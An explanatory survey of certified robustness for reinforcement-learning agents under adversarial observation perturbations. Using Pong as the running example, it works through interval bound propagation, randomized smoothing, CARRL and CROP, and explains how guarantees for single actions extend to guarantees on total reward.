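# Certified robustness of reinforcement learning agents: from guaranteed actions to guaranteed total reward

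## What the attacker may do and what a certificate promises

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by rewarding good outcomes. Most modern agents use a neural network to turn what they observe, such as the pixels of a screen, into an action. A deliberate change to a neural network's input, often too small for a person to notice, can completely change its output, so an attacker who can tamper with an agent's observations can steer it into bad decisions. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the agent's action, or that none can push its total reward below a stated floor.

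### The agent and its game

The computer game Pong is a convenient running example. Two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move only up and down on opposite sides of the screen, and a player who misses the ball concedes a point. A full game goes to 21 points, so the agent's final score lies between −21 and +21. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) points out that an agent can learn to play Pong optimally, so if such an agent loses under attack, weak play is not the reason.

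The state is the full situation at one moment: the positions of the ball and paddles, and the ball's speed and direction. The agent receives only an observation of the state, usually a greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels, and keeps the last few images because a single one does not show which way the ball is moving. At each step the agent picks an action (up, down or stay), the game moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, here +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from its observations.

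The return is the total reward of one episode, and the horizon T is the number of steps in it. Some authors discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1; with γ = 1, the return is the plain sum. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses a shortened Pong that ends after the first point, typically after about 100 steps, with a return of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This game is small enough to be useful for examples.

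Many agents in this literature choose actions by Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. A deep Q-network estimates these values with a neural network, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the ball is about to reach the agent's side and the network gives "up" 0.9 and "down" 0.2. An attacker must distort the image enough to close this wide gap, but if the attack succeeds, the agent loses the point. When the ball is flying away, the values might be 0.81 and 0.80. The attacker can then flip the action easily but gains almost nothing by it.

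### The observation attack and its two budgets

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard definition of an observation attack. In state s, the adversary shows the agent a different state ν(s). The agent acts on ν(s), but the environment still transitions from s. In Pong, the attack changes the image of the ball but not its actual position. The paper's own example is a car that plans its route from a false GPS position and drives into a wall. A certificate against observation attacks doesn't protect against threats outside this definition, such as an adversary who alters the physics of the environment or an opponent who beats the agent by playing strangely.

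Very small changes are enough to do harm. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, worsened a Pong agent's play with a perturbation so small that it disappears when the image is stored in ordinary 8-bit encoding. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found crafted perturbations orders of magnitude more effective than random noise on the same game, so an agent that tolerates a noisy camera may still be defenceless against an attacker. Playing well does not by itself protect an agent either. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state toy problem, the optimal policy gets no reward when an adversary makes it mistake the states for one another, while a policy that acts at random still gets some.

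Without a limit on the perturbation, the attacker could blank the screen and no guarantee would be possible. A norm measures the size of the perturbation δ. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so a limit on it lets the attacker trade a big change in one pixel for small changes in many. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an l2 norm of 1 allows a change of 255 grey levels in one pixel, 25 levels in 100 pixels, or 8 levels in 1,000. The two norms can differ greatly for the same attack. On an 84 × 84 image, a shift of one grey level in every pixel has an l∞ norm of 1/255, about 0.004, and an l2 norm of 84/255, about 0.33.

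An episode has many observations, and there are two ways to ration the attacker:

- The per-step budget ε limits every perturbation separately: ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε at each step t.
- The episode budget B limits the combined size: √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ B, with the l2 norm throughout. The attacker may divide it among the steps as it likes.

In the l2 norm, a per-step budget converts directly into an episode budget. If each of the T perturbations has norm at most ε, their squared norms sum to at most Tε², so their combined norm is at most ε√T. Every attack within the per-step budget ε is therefore also within the episode budget B = ε√T, and a lower bound on return under the episode budget also holds under the per-step budget. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) relies on this step. However, an attack within the episode budget can exceed the per-step limit. With ε = 0.1 and T = 100, the episode budget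 is 1, and an attacker can use all of it on the one frame in which the ball reaches the paddle, which is ten times the per-step limit. A per-step guarantee would need ε = 1 at all 100 steps to cover that attacker.

The agent keeps several past images in memory, so the definition of the attack must specify whether the attacker may alter an old image again at every step. Kumar and colleagues let the attacker alter each image only once, when it arrives, and the altered image then stays in memory without further changes.

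What the attacker knows matters as well as how much it can change. Zhang and colleagues assume a fixed adversary, which follows the same rule throughout and bases each perturbation only on the current state. Many published attacks fit this description. An adaptive adversary instead chooses each perturbation after seeing the earlier states, noisy observations and actions. Kumar and colleagues prove their guarantee against this kind of adversary. A budget for the whole episode more or less requires it, because the attacker has to track how much of the budget is left. In Kos and Song's Pong experiments, an attacker that used the agent's value estimates to decide when to strike was more efficient than one that perturbed every frame.

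Some certificates hold whether or not the attacker is adaptive. If no perturbation within ε can change the action in a given state, it does not matter how the attacker chose its perturbation. Adaptivity becomes a problem when the agent protects itself with random noise, because the attacker can then react to noise that has already been drawn.

### What exactly is guaranteed

An action certificate applies to a single state. Wu and colleagues define the ideal radius at state s as the largest size up to which every perturbation δ leaves the action unchanged, π(s + δ) = π(s). Practical methods compute a certified radius, which is provably no larger than the ideal one. If the certified radius at some frame is 0.3 and the attacker's per-step budget is 0.2, the attacker cannot change the action at that frame.

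A return certificate concerns the whole episode. The return is usually random, because the game may contain chance events and the agent may add noise of its own, so it matters which feature of the return the certificate bounds. Suppose an agent playing shortened Pong would win 90% of its rounds under the worst attack within the budget. Its mean return is 0.9. Its median return, the 50th percentile, is 1 because it wins more than half the rounds, but its 5th percentile is 0 because it loses 10% of them. The absolute floor, a value that every episode must reach, is also 0, which is vacuous in this game because no agent can do worse. The same agent under the same attack can therefore have a perfect certificate or an empty one, depending on the quantity bounded. A floor on the mean can hide rare disasters, a percentile bound covers only a share of episodes, and the absolute floor depends entirely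 on the worst possible episode.

Action certificates also don't show whether an agent performs well. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate for a classifier guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct; a classifier that gives every input the same answer is certifiable everywhere but useless. Similarly, a Pong agent that never moves its paddle has an unlimited certified radius at every frame, but it loses. A floor on the return would reveal this, because the reward measures how well the agent plays.

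Another objection is that an input an attacker has already altered can also carry a certificate. This matters less for an agent if the attacker stays within the budget ε. If the certified radius around the received frame is larger than ε, the true frame lies inside that radius, and the agent takes the same action it would have taken without the attack. But if the attacker's budget is unknown, the certificate can't be used to tell a clean frame from an altered one.

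### Surviving attacks is weaker than having a proof

Most work on robustness is empirical and reports how well the agent scores under the best known attacks. Such a test can show that an agent is fragile but not that it is robust, because a good score may mean only that the attack was weak. There is reason to suspect this, since stronger attacks later broke many of the heuristic defences. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an image of a handwritten eight. A standard gradient-based search, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no perturbation of size 0.1 that fooled the paper's small network. Exhaustive search found one that made the network read the eight as a two.

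An agent's worst-case return lies between the certified floor and its return under the strongest known attack. This gap can be wide. When Kumar and colleagues attacked their own defended agents, the agents did much better than the certificates guaranteed, and the researchers could not tell whether the certificates were too pessimistic or the attack was too weak. A missing certificate does not prove that an agent is vulnerable, because most practical methods are conservative, and when they fail to certify a radius, a successful attack within it may or may not exist. Exact methods can determine whether one exists, but according to Cohen and colleagues, as of 2019 nobody had shown them to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations.

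A certificate carries a qualification such as "with 95% confidence" when its proof needs a probability that nobody can compute exactly, such as how often a noisy agent wins without an attacker. Researchers must then estimate the probability by having the agent play. Kumar and colleagues use 10,000 episodes. If the agent wins 9,000 of them, standard statistics give a lower limit of about 0.895 for its true winning rate, and a theorem converts this limit into a floor on its winning rate under attack. The 95% refers only to the sampling. If they repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh episodes, the limit would be too high in at most 5% of the repetitions. The 95% does not mean that the agent reaches the floor in 95% of its episodes, or that 5% of attacks get through. When the limit is right, the floor holds against every attack within the budget.

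The risk of error adds up when a guarantee combines several estimates. On Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps, Kumar and colleagues estimate the reward separately at each step. To have 95% confidence in the total, they require 99.975% confidence in each of the 200 estimates.

### Pushing an interval through a network

Most certificates for agents build on two techniques for image classifiers. The simpler one, interval bound propagation, tracks a box of inputs through the network. Under an l∞ budget of ε, each input value x can become any value between x − ε and x + ε. For each unit in each layer, the method computes an interval guaranteed to contain every value the unit can take.

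Gowal and colleagues describe a box by its centre μ and its half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and offset b moves the centre to Wμ + b and changes the half-width to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, because in the worst case all the errors add up. An activation function that never decreases can be applied directly to the two ends of each interval. One example is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

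A toy controller for Pong shows how the method works and where it fails. The ball is at height 0.6, the paddle is at 0.4, and the attacker can change each input by up to ε = 0.05. A hidden unit h subtracts the paddle height from the ball height and applies a ReLU. Its interval has centre 0.2 and half-width 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so it runs from 0.1 to 0.3. If the score for "up" is 2h and the score for "stay" is h, their intervals are 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.3. These overlap, so comparing them does not certify "up", even though "up" always scores higher because 2h exceeds h for every positive h. The comparison fails because it treats the two scores as if they could vary independently, although both depend on the same h.

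Gowal and colleagues remove this error by merging the last linear layer with the comparison. They bound the difference 2h − h = h directly and find that it is at least 0.1. The same slack remains in the earlier layers and accumulates, so the bounds for an ordinary network are often too loose to be useful. They therefore trained the network to have tight interval bounds. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, they lowered the verified error rate for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel from an earlier 78.22% to 67.96%, which still leaves about two in three images without a verified correct answer.

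### Randomized smoothing

The second technique uses only the network's outputs. It certifies a new classifier g rather than the original classifier f. To classify an input, g runs f on many copies of it, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the class that f outputs most often.

The formula uses the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from this distribution falls below z; for example, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. The inverse Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw falls below with probability p; for example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

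Suppose there are two classes and f gives the answer A on a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that g answers A for every input within l2 distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 the radius is 0.64. With more than two classes, where p_A and p_B are the shares of the winner and the runner-up, it is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

An attacker who adds δ to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof uses only the fact that f answers A on a share p of the original cloud, and considers the classifier that fits this fact but answers A least often on the shifted cloud. This worst-case classifier divides the space along a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the side away from the shift. Its share of A-answers on the shifted cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a perturbation of size 0.5 lowers the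 share from 0.9 to Φ(0.28), about 0.61, so A is still the majority answer. The share reaches one half when ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p). Since f could be this worst-case classifier, no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

Because the argument assumes nothing about the network, it works for networks of any size, and Cohen and colleagues could certify classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs. Their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was provably right on 49% of the images, compared with 67% accuracy without an attack. More noise allows larger radii but blurs the image. For a radius of 3 they needed four times the noise, and the figures fell to 12% and 44%. Certification also takes a lot of computation. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image to estimate p, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate each time. Sampling also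 limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies yield the same answer, one can conclude only that p is very near 1, which certifies a radius just under 4σ.

Adding noise to every frame is not enough to extend this guarantee to an agent. The proof compares two noise distributions with the same shape but different centres, so it assumes that the attacker chooses δ before the noise is drawn. Kumar and colleagues describe a two-step episode in which this assumption fails. The agent's first action reveals something about the noise in its first observation, and the attacker uses that information to choose the second perturbation. The joint distribution of the two noisy observations is then no longer a shifted copy of the original, so the formula for R does not apply.

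## Certifying a single action

Like a classifier, an agent takes in an observation at each step and picks one of a few possible outputs, so both techniques from image classification carry over to a single action with modest changes. However, a verification tool can simply flag an image as unsafe to classify, while a Pong agent has to choose an action at every step, even when none is provably safe. Some of the agent's mistakes are also worse than others, whereas a classifier's usually all count the same.

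### Choosing the action with the best worst case

In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) built CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning) around this difference. CARRL takes a trained deep Q-network and changes only the rule for picking an action.

Suppose the agent receives an observation o and knows the attacker's per-step budget ε. The true state must then lie within ε of o. For each action a, the worst case is the lowest value that the network gives to a anywhere in this region:

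W(a) = min Q(s, a) over all states s within ε of o.

An ordinary agent takes the action with the highest Q(o, a), and an ideal robust agent would take the one with the highest W(a). Finding W(a) exactly is NP-complete for networks with ReLUs, so it is too slow for a robot that has to react in real time. CARRL instead computes a provable lower bound L(a) on W(a) and takes the action with the highest L(a).

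The computation starts, like interval bound propagation, with an interval from l to u for the input z of each ReLU. On an interval that lies entirely on one side of zero, a ReLU is already linear. If zero lies inside the interval, the ReLU is undecided, and its bent graph fits between two parallel lines:

- the lower line, u/(u − l) · z
- the upper line, u/(u − l) · (z − l)

Replacing every undecided ReLU by one of these lines turns the network into a linear function of the input that never exceeds the original. A linear function is easy to minimise over a box. If its weights are Aᵢ and its constant is Γ, then under an l∞ budget the minimum is

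L(a) = Σ Aᵢoᵢ + Γ − Σ εᵢ|Aᵢ|.

Each input here has its own budget εᵢ, because a robot's observation mixes positions, angles and speeds in different units, and the agent may observe some of them exactly.

A network with one input and one ReLU illustrates this. Let x be the height of the ball above the paddle in Pong, and let h = ReLU(x). The network assigns a value of 0.4 + 2h to "up" and 0.5 − 0.2h to "stay". The agent observes a height of 0.1 and the perturbation budget is 0.2, so the true x lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The ReLU could be active or inactive in this range, so we bound h between two lines of slope 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which are 0.75x and 0.75(x + 0.1).

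The value of "up" rises with h, so its lower bound uses the lower line. This gives 0.4 + 1.5x, which is smallest at x = −0.1. The value of "stay" falls with h, so its lower bound uses the upper line. This gives 0.5 − 0.15(x + 0.1), which is smallest at x = 0.3.

| Action | Value at the observation | Exact worst case | CARRL's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Stay | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

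The ordinary agent goes up, which is a mistake if the ball is really below the paddle. CARRL stays. Its bound for "up" is 0.15 too low, but it still ranks the two actions correctly. If the exact worst case of "stay" had been 0.30, with a tight bound, CARRL would have stayed even though going up was the better choice. Everett and colleagues prove that CARRL matches the ideal robust agent whenever the bounds are a strictly increasing function of the exact worst cases. This condition holds if no ReLU is undecided, because the bounds are then exact.

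### What CARRL's certificate covers

CARRL's certificate is not an action certificate, because the attacker can still change what the agent does. Suppose the true height in the example is 0.1. If the attacker leaves the observation alone, CARRL chooses "stay". If the attacker shows 0.3, the possible heights run from 0.1 to 0.5, the bounds become 0.6 for "up" and 0.4 for "stay", and CARRL chooses "up".

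The certificate limits how much value the agent can lose by choosing an action without knowing the true state. Compared with the action it would have taken had it known that state, the loss is at most the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one. When the agent observes 0.1 and stays, the upper bound for "up" is 1.0 and the lower bound for staying is 0.44, so the loss is at most 1.0 − 0.44 = 0.56. The guarantee is valid but weak. The agent really would lose 0.56 if the ball were at 0.3.

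All of these numbers are the network's estimates of the return, so a lower bound of 0.44 on "stay" does not guarantee a return of 0.44. Everett and colleagues assume that training has converged to the optimal Q-values, which nobody can check for a network of practical size. Even with optimal Q-values, the agent could get a lower return, because an optimal Q-value is the expected return if the agent plays optimally afterwards, and attacks on its later observations may prevent that.

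In experiments, CARRL still recovered much of the score that agents lost under attack. The attacks used gradients to approximate the worst possible attack, so these scores are empirical, not certified. On Cartpole, an ordinary agent's score fell from the maximum of 200 to 105 when the attacker could change each of the four inputs by 0.075. With CARRL set to assume changes of up to 0.1, the score returned to 200. An earlier version of the method, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), raised the score under random noise from 141 to 180.

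Assuming too large a budget can reduce an agent's reward. Everett and colleagues also simulated a vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent, whose position it observed imprecisely. The vehicle's reward dropped once the assumed budget exceeded about 0.2, and with a budget of 2.0 it ran away and never reached its goal. This happened partly because very cautious actions led the vehicle into situations far from its training data, where the Q-values are unreliable. The bounds also become looser as the region grows. In one case the lowest sampled value was 0.3, while the bound was 0.16.

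In the same task, tighter bounds hardly changed the decisions at small budgets. A slower method that computes such bounds with linear programming chose the same action as CARRL more than 99% of the time for budgets below 0.1.

The Pong experiment computes the exact worst case instead of using bounds. The attacker can only move the ball down, by up to 7 pixels, and the agent knows this. The agent can therefore undo each possible shift in turn and run the network on every resulting image, which takes 8 runs for a budget of 7 pixels. The agent did best when its assumed budget was close to the attacker's. Checking every attack works here because there are very few possible attacks. It does not protect against an attacker who can alter every pixel slightly, which the next method addresses.

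### Proving that the action stays the same

An action certificate requires a comparison between actions at the same state, and separate lower bounds are a poor way to make one. Zhang and colleagues bound the difference directly. If a* is the agent's action at state s, they ask whether

Q(ŝ, a*) − Q(ŝ, a) > 0

for every other action a and every ŝ within ε of s. Linear relaxations of the ReLUs, of the kind that CARRL uses, give a lower bound on this difference. If the bound is positive for every other action, no perturbation within the budget can change the decision.

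In the one-ReLU example, "up" exceeds "stay" by 2.2h − 0.1. With a budget of 0.05 around x = 0.1, h is at least 0.05, so the difference is at least 0.01 and "up" is certified. With a budget of 0.2, "up" cannot be certified, because the allowed range includes x = −0.1, where "stay" is the better action.

The action certification rate is the share of steps in an episode at which such a proof succeeds. Zhang and colleagues measured it on four Atari games with an l∞ budget of 1/255, which is one grey level per pixel. For ordinary deep Q-networks, the rate was 0.0 in Pong, Freeway and BankHeist. With adversarial training, which attacked half of the training frames, the rate was 0.0 in all four games.

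To raise the rate, they added a training penalty that grows when some perturbation brings another action's value close to or above that of a*. They tried two ways to find the worst perturbation, which the penalty depends on. A gradient-based search may miss the worst case, while the relaxation may overstate its effect but never understates it. The scores in the table are averages over 50 episodes under a 10-step gradient attack.

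| Game | Score under attack, trained with search | Certification rate | Score under attack, trained with relaxation | Certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | 23.7 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist | 1,006 | 0.0 | 1,232 | 0.984 |
| RoadRunner | 20,402 | 0.0 | 44,732 | 0.475 |

Both Pong agents have a perfect score under attack, but one has a certificate at every frame and the other has none, so a missing certificate is weak evidence that an agent is vulnerable. The relaxation can certify a network partly because the network is trained to have tight bounds, much as Gowal and colleagues did for images. This training can reduce performance. In Freeway, the certified agent scored 30.0 without an attack, compared with 34.0 for an ordinary agent.

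The RoadRunner result is harder to interpret because fewer than half of the actions have a certificate, yet the attack did not reduce the score, even with 50 steps instead of 10. Either most of the uncertified actions are safe too, or changing them does little harm, or a better attack exists. We can't tell which from the rate alone, because it counts every frame equally. An agent with a rate of 0.5 might have certificates at all the frames that decide the game or at none of them.

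*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) still computes the measure in the same way, by running the policy without an attack, collecting the states it visits, and counting those at which no attacker within the budget can change the action. The rate therefore covers only states from episodes without an attack. If an attacker changes the action at one uncertified frame, the game may continue through states that nobody checked, which is the main difficulty in getting from certified actions to a guaranteed return.

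Many robots choose a continuous action, such as the force to apply at each joint. Almost any change in the observation then changes the action slightly, so it is not possible to prove that the action stays exactly the same. Zhang and colleagues instead compute an upper limit on how much the action can change. On five simulated robot tasks, their training made this limit a few times smaller than for ordinary agents. Such a limit is a weaker guarantee, because the effect of a small change in force depends on the robot and its surroundings.

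### Averaging the Q-values over noise

The second mechanism adapts randomized smoothing to Q-networks. Instead of counting votes over noisy copies, as Cohen and colleagues do, Wu and colleagues average the Q-values, in the part of their CROP framework that deals with single actions. At state s, the averaged value of action a is

Q̃(s, a) = the mean of Q(s + Δ, a) over Gaussian noise Δ with standard deviation σ,

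and the noise-averaged policy takes the action with the highest Q̃.

Votes are shares between 0 and 1, but Q-values can lie on any scale. If the network's outputs always lie between V_min and V_max, one can rescale them:

q = (Q̃ − V_min) / (V_max − V_min).

Let q₁ be the rescaled value of the best action and q₂ that of the runner-up. The certified radius is

r = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

The derivation extends the worst-case argument for classifiers from vote shares to averages of any function with values between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ can lower an average q no further than Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖δ‖/σ) and, by symmetry, raise it no further than Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖/σ). The perturbation therefore changes Φ⁻¹(q) by at most ‖δ‖/σ.

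In the worst case, the best action's value falls as fast as possible while the runner-up's rises as fast as possible. They meet when

Φ⁻¹(q₁) − ‖δ‖/σ = Φ⁻¹(q₂) + ‖δ‖/σ,

and solving for ‖δ‖ gives r. The factor of one half is there because the gap closes from both sides.

If q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.842 and Φ⁻¹(0.6) ≈ 0.253, so r = 0.25 × 0.588 ≈ 0.147. At this distance, both values could be about 0.71. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an l2 radius of 0.147 allows a change of up to 37 grey levels if only one pixel changes, but less than half a grey level per pixel if all pixels of an 84 × 84 image change equally.

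The certificate also holds against an adaptive adversary, because a policy that acts on an exact average reveals no individual noise draws for the attacker to exploit.

### Sampling and the range of the Q-values

Nobody can compute the exact average, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from m = 10,000 noisy copies of each observation. To allow for sampling error they use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent values in a known range. With probability at least 1 − α, the true mean is no more than

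(V_max − V_min) √(ln(1/α) / 2m)

below the estimate, and the same holds for the other direction. With α = 0.05 and m = 10,000 the margin is 1.2% of the range. The method subtracts it from the best action's value and adds it to the runner-up's. In the example, 0.8 and 0.6 become about 0.788 and 0.612, and the radius shrinks from 0.147 to 0.128.

The method issues no certificate if the two estimates differ by less than about 2.4% of the range, which is twice the margin. In the earlier Pong example, where the ball is flying away, the values are 0.81 and 0.80. If values range from 0 to 1, this gap is 1% of the range, which is too small. Certifying any radius would take about 60,000 samples.

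The confidence level is also lower than the 95% that applies to each margin. Either of the two margins may fail with probability 5%, so both are guaranteed to hold together with probability only 90%. With more than two actions, each additional rival needs its own margin, which lowers the guarantee further. Over an episode of 500 steps, this would permit dozens of false certificates, though the true number is probably much smaller because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. The theorem also concerns exact averages, while during play the agent acts on sampled ones and, unlike Cohen and colleagues' classifier, never abstains. Near the edge of the certified radius, the two averages can be almost equal, so sampling error alone may change which action the agent chooses.

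The range is a weak point because nobody knows it in advance. Wu and colleagues estimate V_min and V_max by running the agent and recording its Q-values. An unvisited state, or a noisy image unlike any in the game, could produce a Q-value outside this range, and the theorem would no longer apply.

To fix this, they clip every output to the estimated range before averaging. The clipped values always lie in that range, so the certificate is valid even if the estimate is wrong, provided that the agent also acts on clipped values. A bad estimate can still shrink the certified radius or make the agent choose worse actions. Suppose two actions have averaged values of 8 and 6. A range from 0 to 10 rescales them to 0.8 and 0.6, as in the example, and gives a radius of 0.147 before the sampling margin. A needlessly wide range from −10 to 10 rescales them to 0.9 and 0.8, which reduces the radius to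 0.110. With a range from 0 to 5, clipping could turn both values into 5, and the agent could no longer tell which action is better.

### Results on Freeway and Pong

Wu and colleagues applied the method to agents from nine training methods across four environments, though they did not test every training method in every environment. Their main comparison on Atari covers six: standard training, training with random noise, adversarial training, the two versions of Zhang and colleagues' penalty, and RadialRL, which trains against a bound on the worst-case loss. They ran 10 episodes of 500 steps for each setting. They tested CARRL only in Cartpole and a driving simulation because they consider it unsuitable for observations as large as Atari images.

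In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, RadialRL had the largest certified radii at every noise level up to σ = 1.0, where its radius reached 1.6. A change of that size, spread evenly over an 84 × 84 image, alters each pixel by almost five grey levels. With more noise, RadialRL's radius began to shrink, while the radii for both versions of Zhang and colleagues' agents kept growing and exceeded 2.0 at σ = 4.0. Agents from standard, noise-augmented and adversarial training had small radii throughout, and more noise did not increase them. Averaging therefore makes an agent robust only if its network still produces useful values under noise.

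In Pong, the agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with the relaxation did best, but all the agents tolerated far less noise. A σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited nearly all of them, which keeps the radii small. Even if the best action always had the highest possible value and the runner-up the lowest, the sampling margin would lower q₁ to 0.988 and raise q₂ to 0.012, so the radius could not exceed 2.25σ, which is less than 0.07 when σ = 0.03.

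The formula shows why more noise can help in one game and not in another. The radius is proportional to σ, so doubling σ to 1.0 in the earlier example would double the radius to 0.29 if the averaged values stayed at 0.8 and 0.6. But noise also brings the values of different actions closer together. If they moved to 0.72 and 0.66, the radius would be only 0.085, smaller than at σ = 0.5. A Freeway agent whose values stay apart under heavy noise therefore gets a larger radius from a larger σ. In Pong, the shrinking gap between values outweighs the benefit of increasing σ even at small σ.

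The radii in Pong also rise and fall with the play. Wu and colleagues followed two rallies of about 80 frames each, and both had the same pattern:

- While the ball flies towards the opponent, the radius is small, because no move by the agent is critical.
- After the opponent returns the ball, the radius grows gradually as the agent gets into position.
- As the ball approaches the agent's paddle, the radius rises quickly, because each move now decides whether the agent reaches it.
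- When the opponent misses and the ball leaves the screen, the radius collapses.

This is reassuring for Pong, because the attacker can most easily change the actions that matter least. An average over frames can therefore be misleading, since many of the uncertified frames may be idle ones. The formula produces this pattern only if the Q-values are right. A radius is large wherever the network assigns very different values to the actions, so a network that wrongly rates a bad action far above the others at a critical moment would also have a large radius there.

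### How the two mechanisms compare

| | CARRL | Zhang and colleagues' certificate | CROP's action certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Floor on the estimated value of the chosen action | Action stays the same | Action of the noise-averaged policy stays the same |
| Certainty | Full | Full | Subject to sampling error |
| Access needed | Network weights | Network weights | Network outputs |
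| Budget in the main experiments | Per input, l∞ | l∞, 1/255 | l2 |
| Actions | Discrete | Discrete, with a weaker form for continuous ones | Discrete |

The methods differ greatly in computing time. On an ordinary processor, Everett and colleagues' method took 0.68 milliseconds per decision on Cartpole, compared with 0.24 for the plain network, and 1.85 compared with 0.30 in the collision-avoidance task. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 runs of the network took between 2 and 9 seconds on a graphics card. An agent that follows the noise-averaged policy has to average at every step of play, not just when someone wants a certificate, so at this sample size it could not play Pong in real time. Using fewer samples would make it faster but widen the margins.

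Researchers disagree about how large a network the bounding methods can handle. Everett and colleagues note that the running time of their bounds grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and suggest that CARRL could work in real time on larger tasks. Wu and colleagues describe it as suitable only for low-dimensional tasks. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that training matters more than speed. They computed bounds for networks that play Atari games from images, and the bounds certified nearly every action for some networks with the right training but none for networks without it. Someone who cannot retrain a finished Atari agent will therefore probably get no guarantees from this approach. Averaging over noise produces a radius for any network, although the radius was small for ordinarily trained Atari agents.

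In principle, none of the three approaches requires a Q-network. Many agents have a policy network that scores each action, and Everett and colleagues show how to apply their lower bounds to these scores. Wu and colleagues propose smoothing the policy function in the same way, but their experiments cover only Q-values.

Certificates in different norms are hard to compare, even for the same trained agent. In Pong, the agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with the relaxation is certified at every frame against a change of one grey level in every pixel. CROP's radius for the noise-averaged version of this agent is below 0.07 at the noise levels that suit the game, so it does not cover that attack, whose l2 norm is about 0.33. However, a radius close to 0.07 would cover a change of 17 grey levels in a single pixel, which the l∞ certificate does not cover.

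## From certified actions to a certified total reward

An action certificate covers one decision, but an agent in shortened Pong makes about 100 decisions before the point ends. If the game has no chance events and every decision has a certificate, a guarantee for the whole episode follows. Episodes are difficult to certify when a few decisions lack certificates.

### When every action has a certificate

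Suppose the agent plays one episode without an attack, and we compute the certified radius rₜ at each state it visits. Wu and colleagues point out that in a deterministic environment no attack can change the return of this episode if

ε < min(r₀, r₁, …, r_{T−1}).

This all-steps condition works because the attack never moves the game off the recorded path, so no other state needs a certificate. The attacked game starts in the same true state as the recorded episode. Because ε is below r₀, the agent takes the same action despite the perturbation, and a deterministic environment returns the same reward and next state. The same argument applies at the next step with r₁, and so on to the end.

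The guarantee holds against an adaptive adversary, as do the action certificates it rests on. It also holds for an episode budget B, since no single perturbation can be larger than B. However, each radius has to cover the combined perturbation to everything the network reads at that step. If the network reads four stored images and the attacker has altered each by ε in the l2 norm, the combined perturbation is 2ε.

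Zhang and colleagues met the condition in Pong. Every frame of their test episodes had a certificate, so no change of up to one grey level per pixel could have altered the score in those episodes.

### What breaks the argument

One uncertified step can remove most of the guarantee. On Cartpole, where the agent earns a point for each step the pole stays up, the guarantee covers only the first 20 points if step 21 is the first without a certificate. Later certificates don't help, because they apply to states the agent may never reach if the attacker changes its action at step 21.

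Long episodes make such a gap likely. If each step has a 99% chance of being certifiable, independently of the others, then every step of a 100-step episode is certifiable with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

| Share of steps with a certificate | All of 10 steps pass | All of 100 steps pass | All of 500 steps pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 99.99% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

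Zhang and colleagues' agent reached a certification rate of 98.4% in BankHeist, but if failures were independent, only one episode in five would get through 100 steps with every action certified.

Real failures tend to cluster, which can help. If all the uncertified frames fall in one episode out of ten, the other nine pass. Clustering probably doesn't help much in Pong, because every rally has idle frames with small radii. The smallest radius limits the budget for the whole guarantee, even though a wrong move in that frame has almost no effect on the reward.

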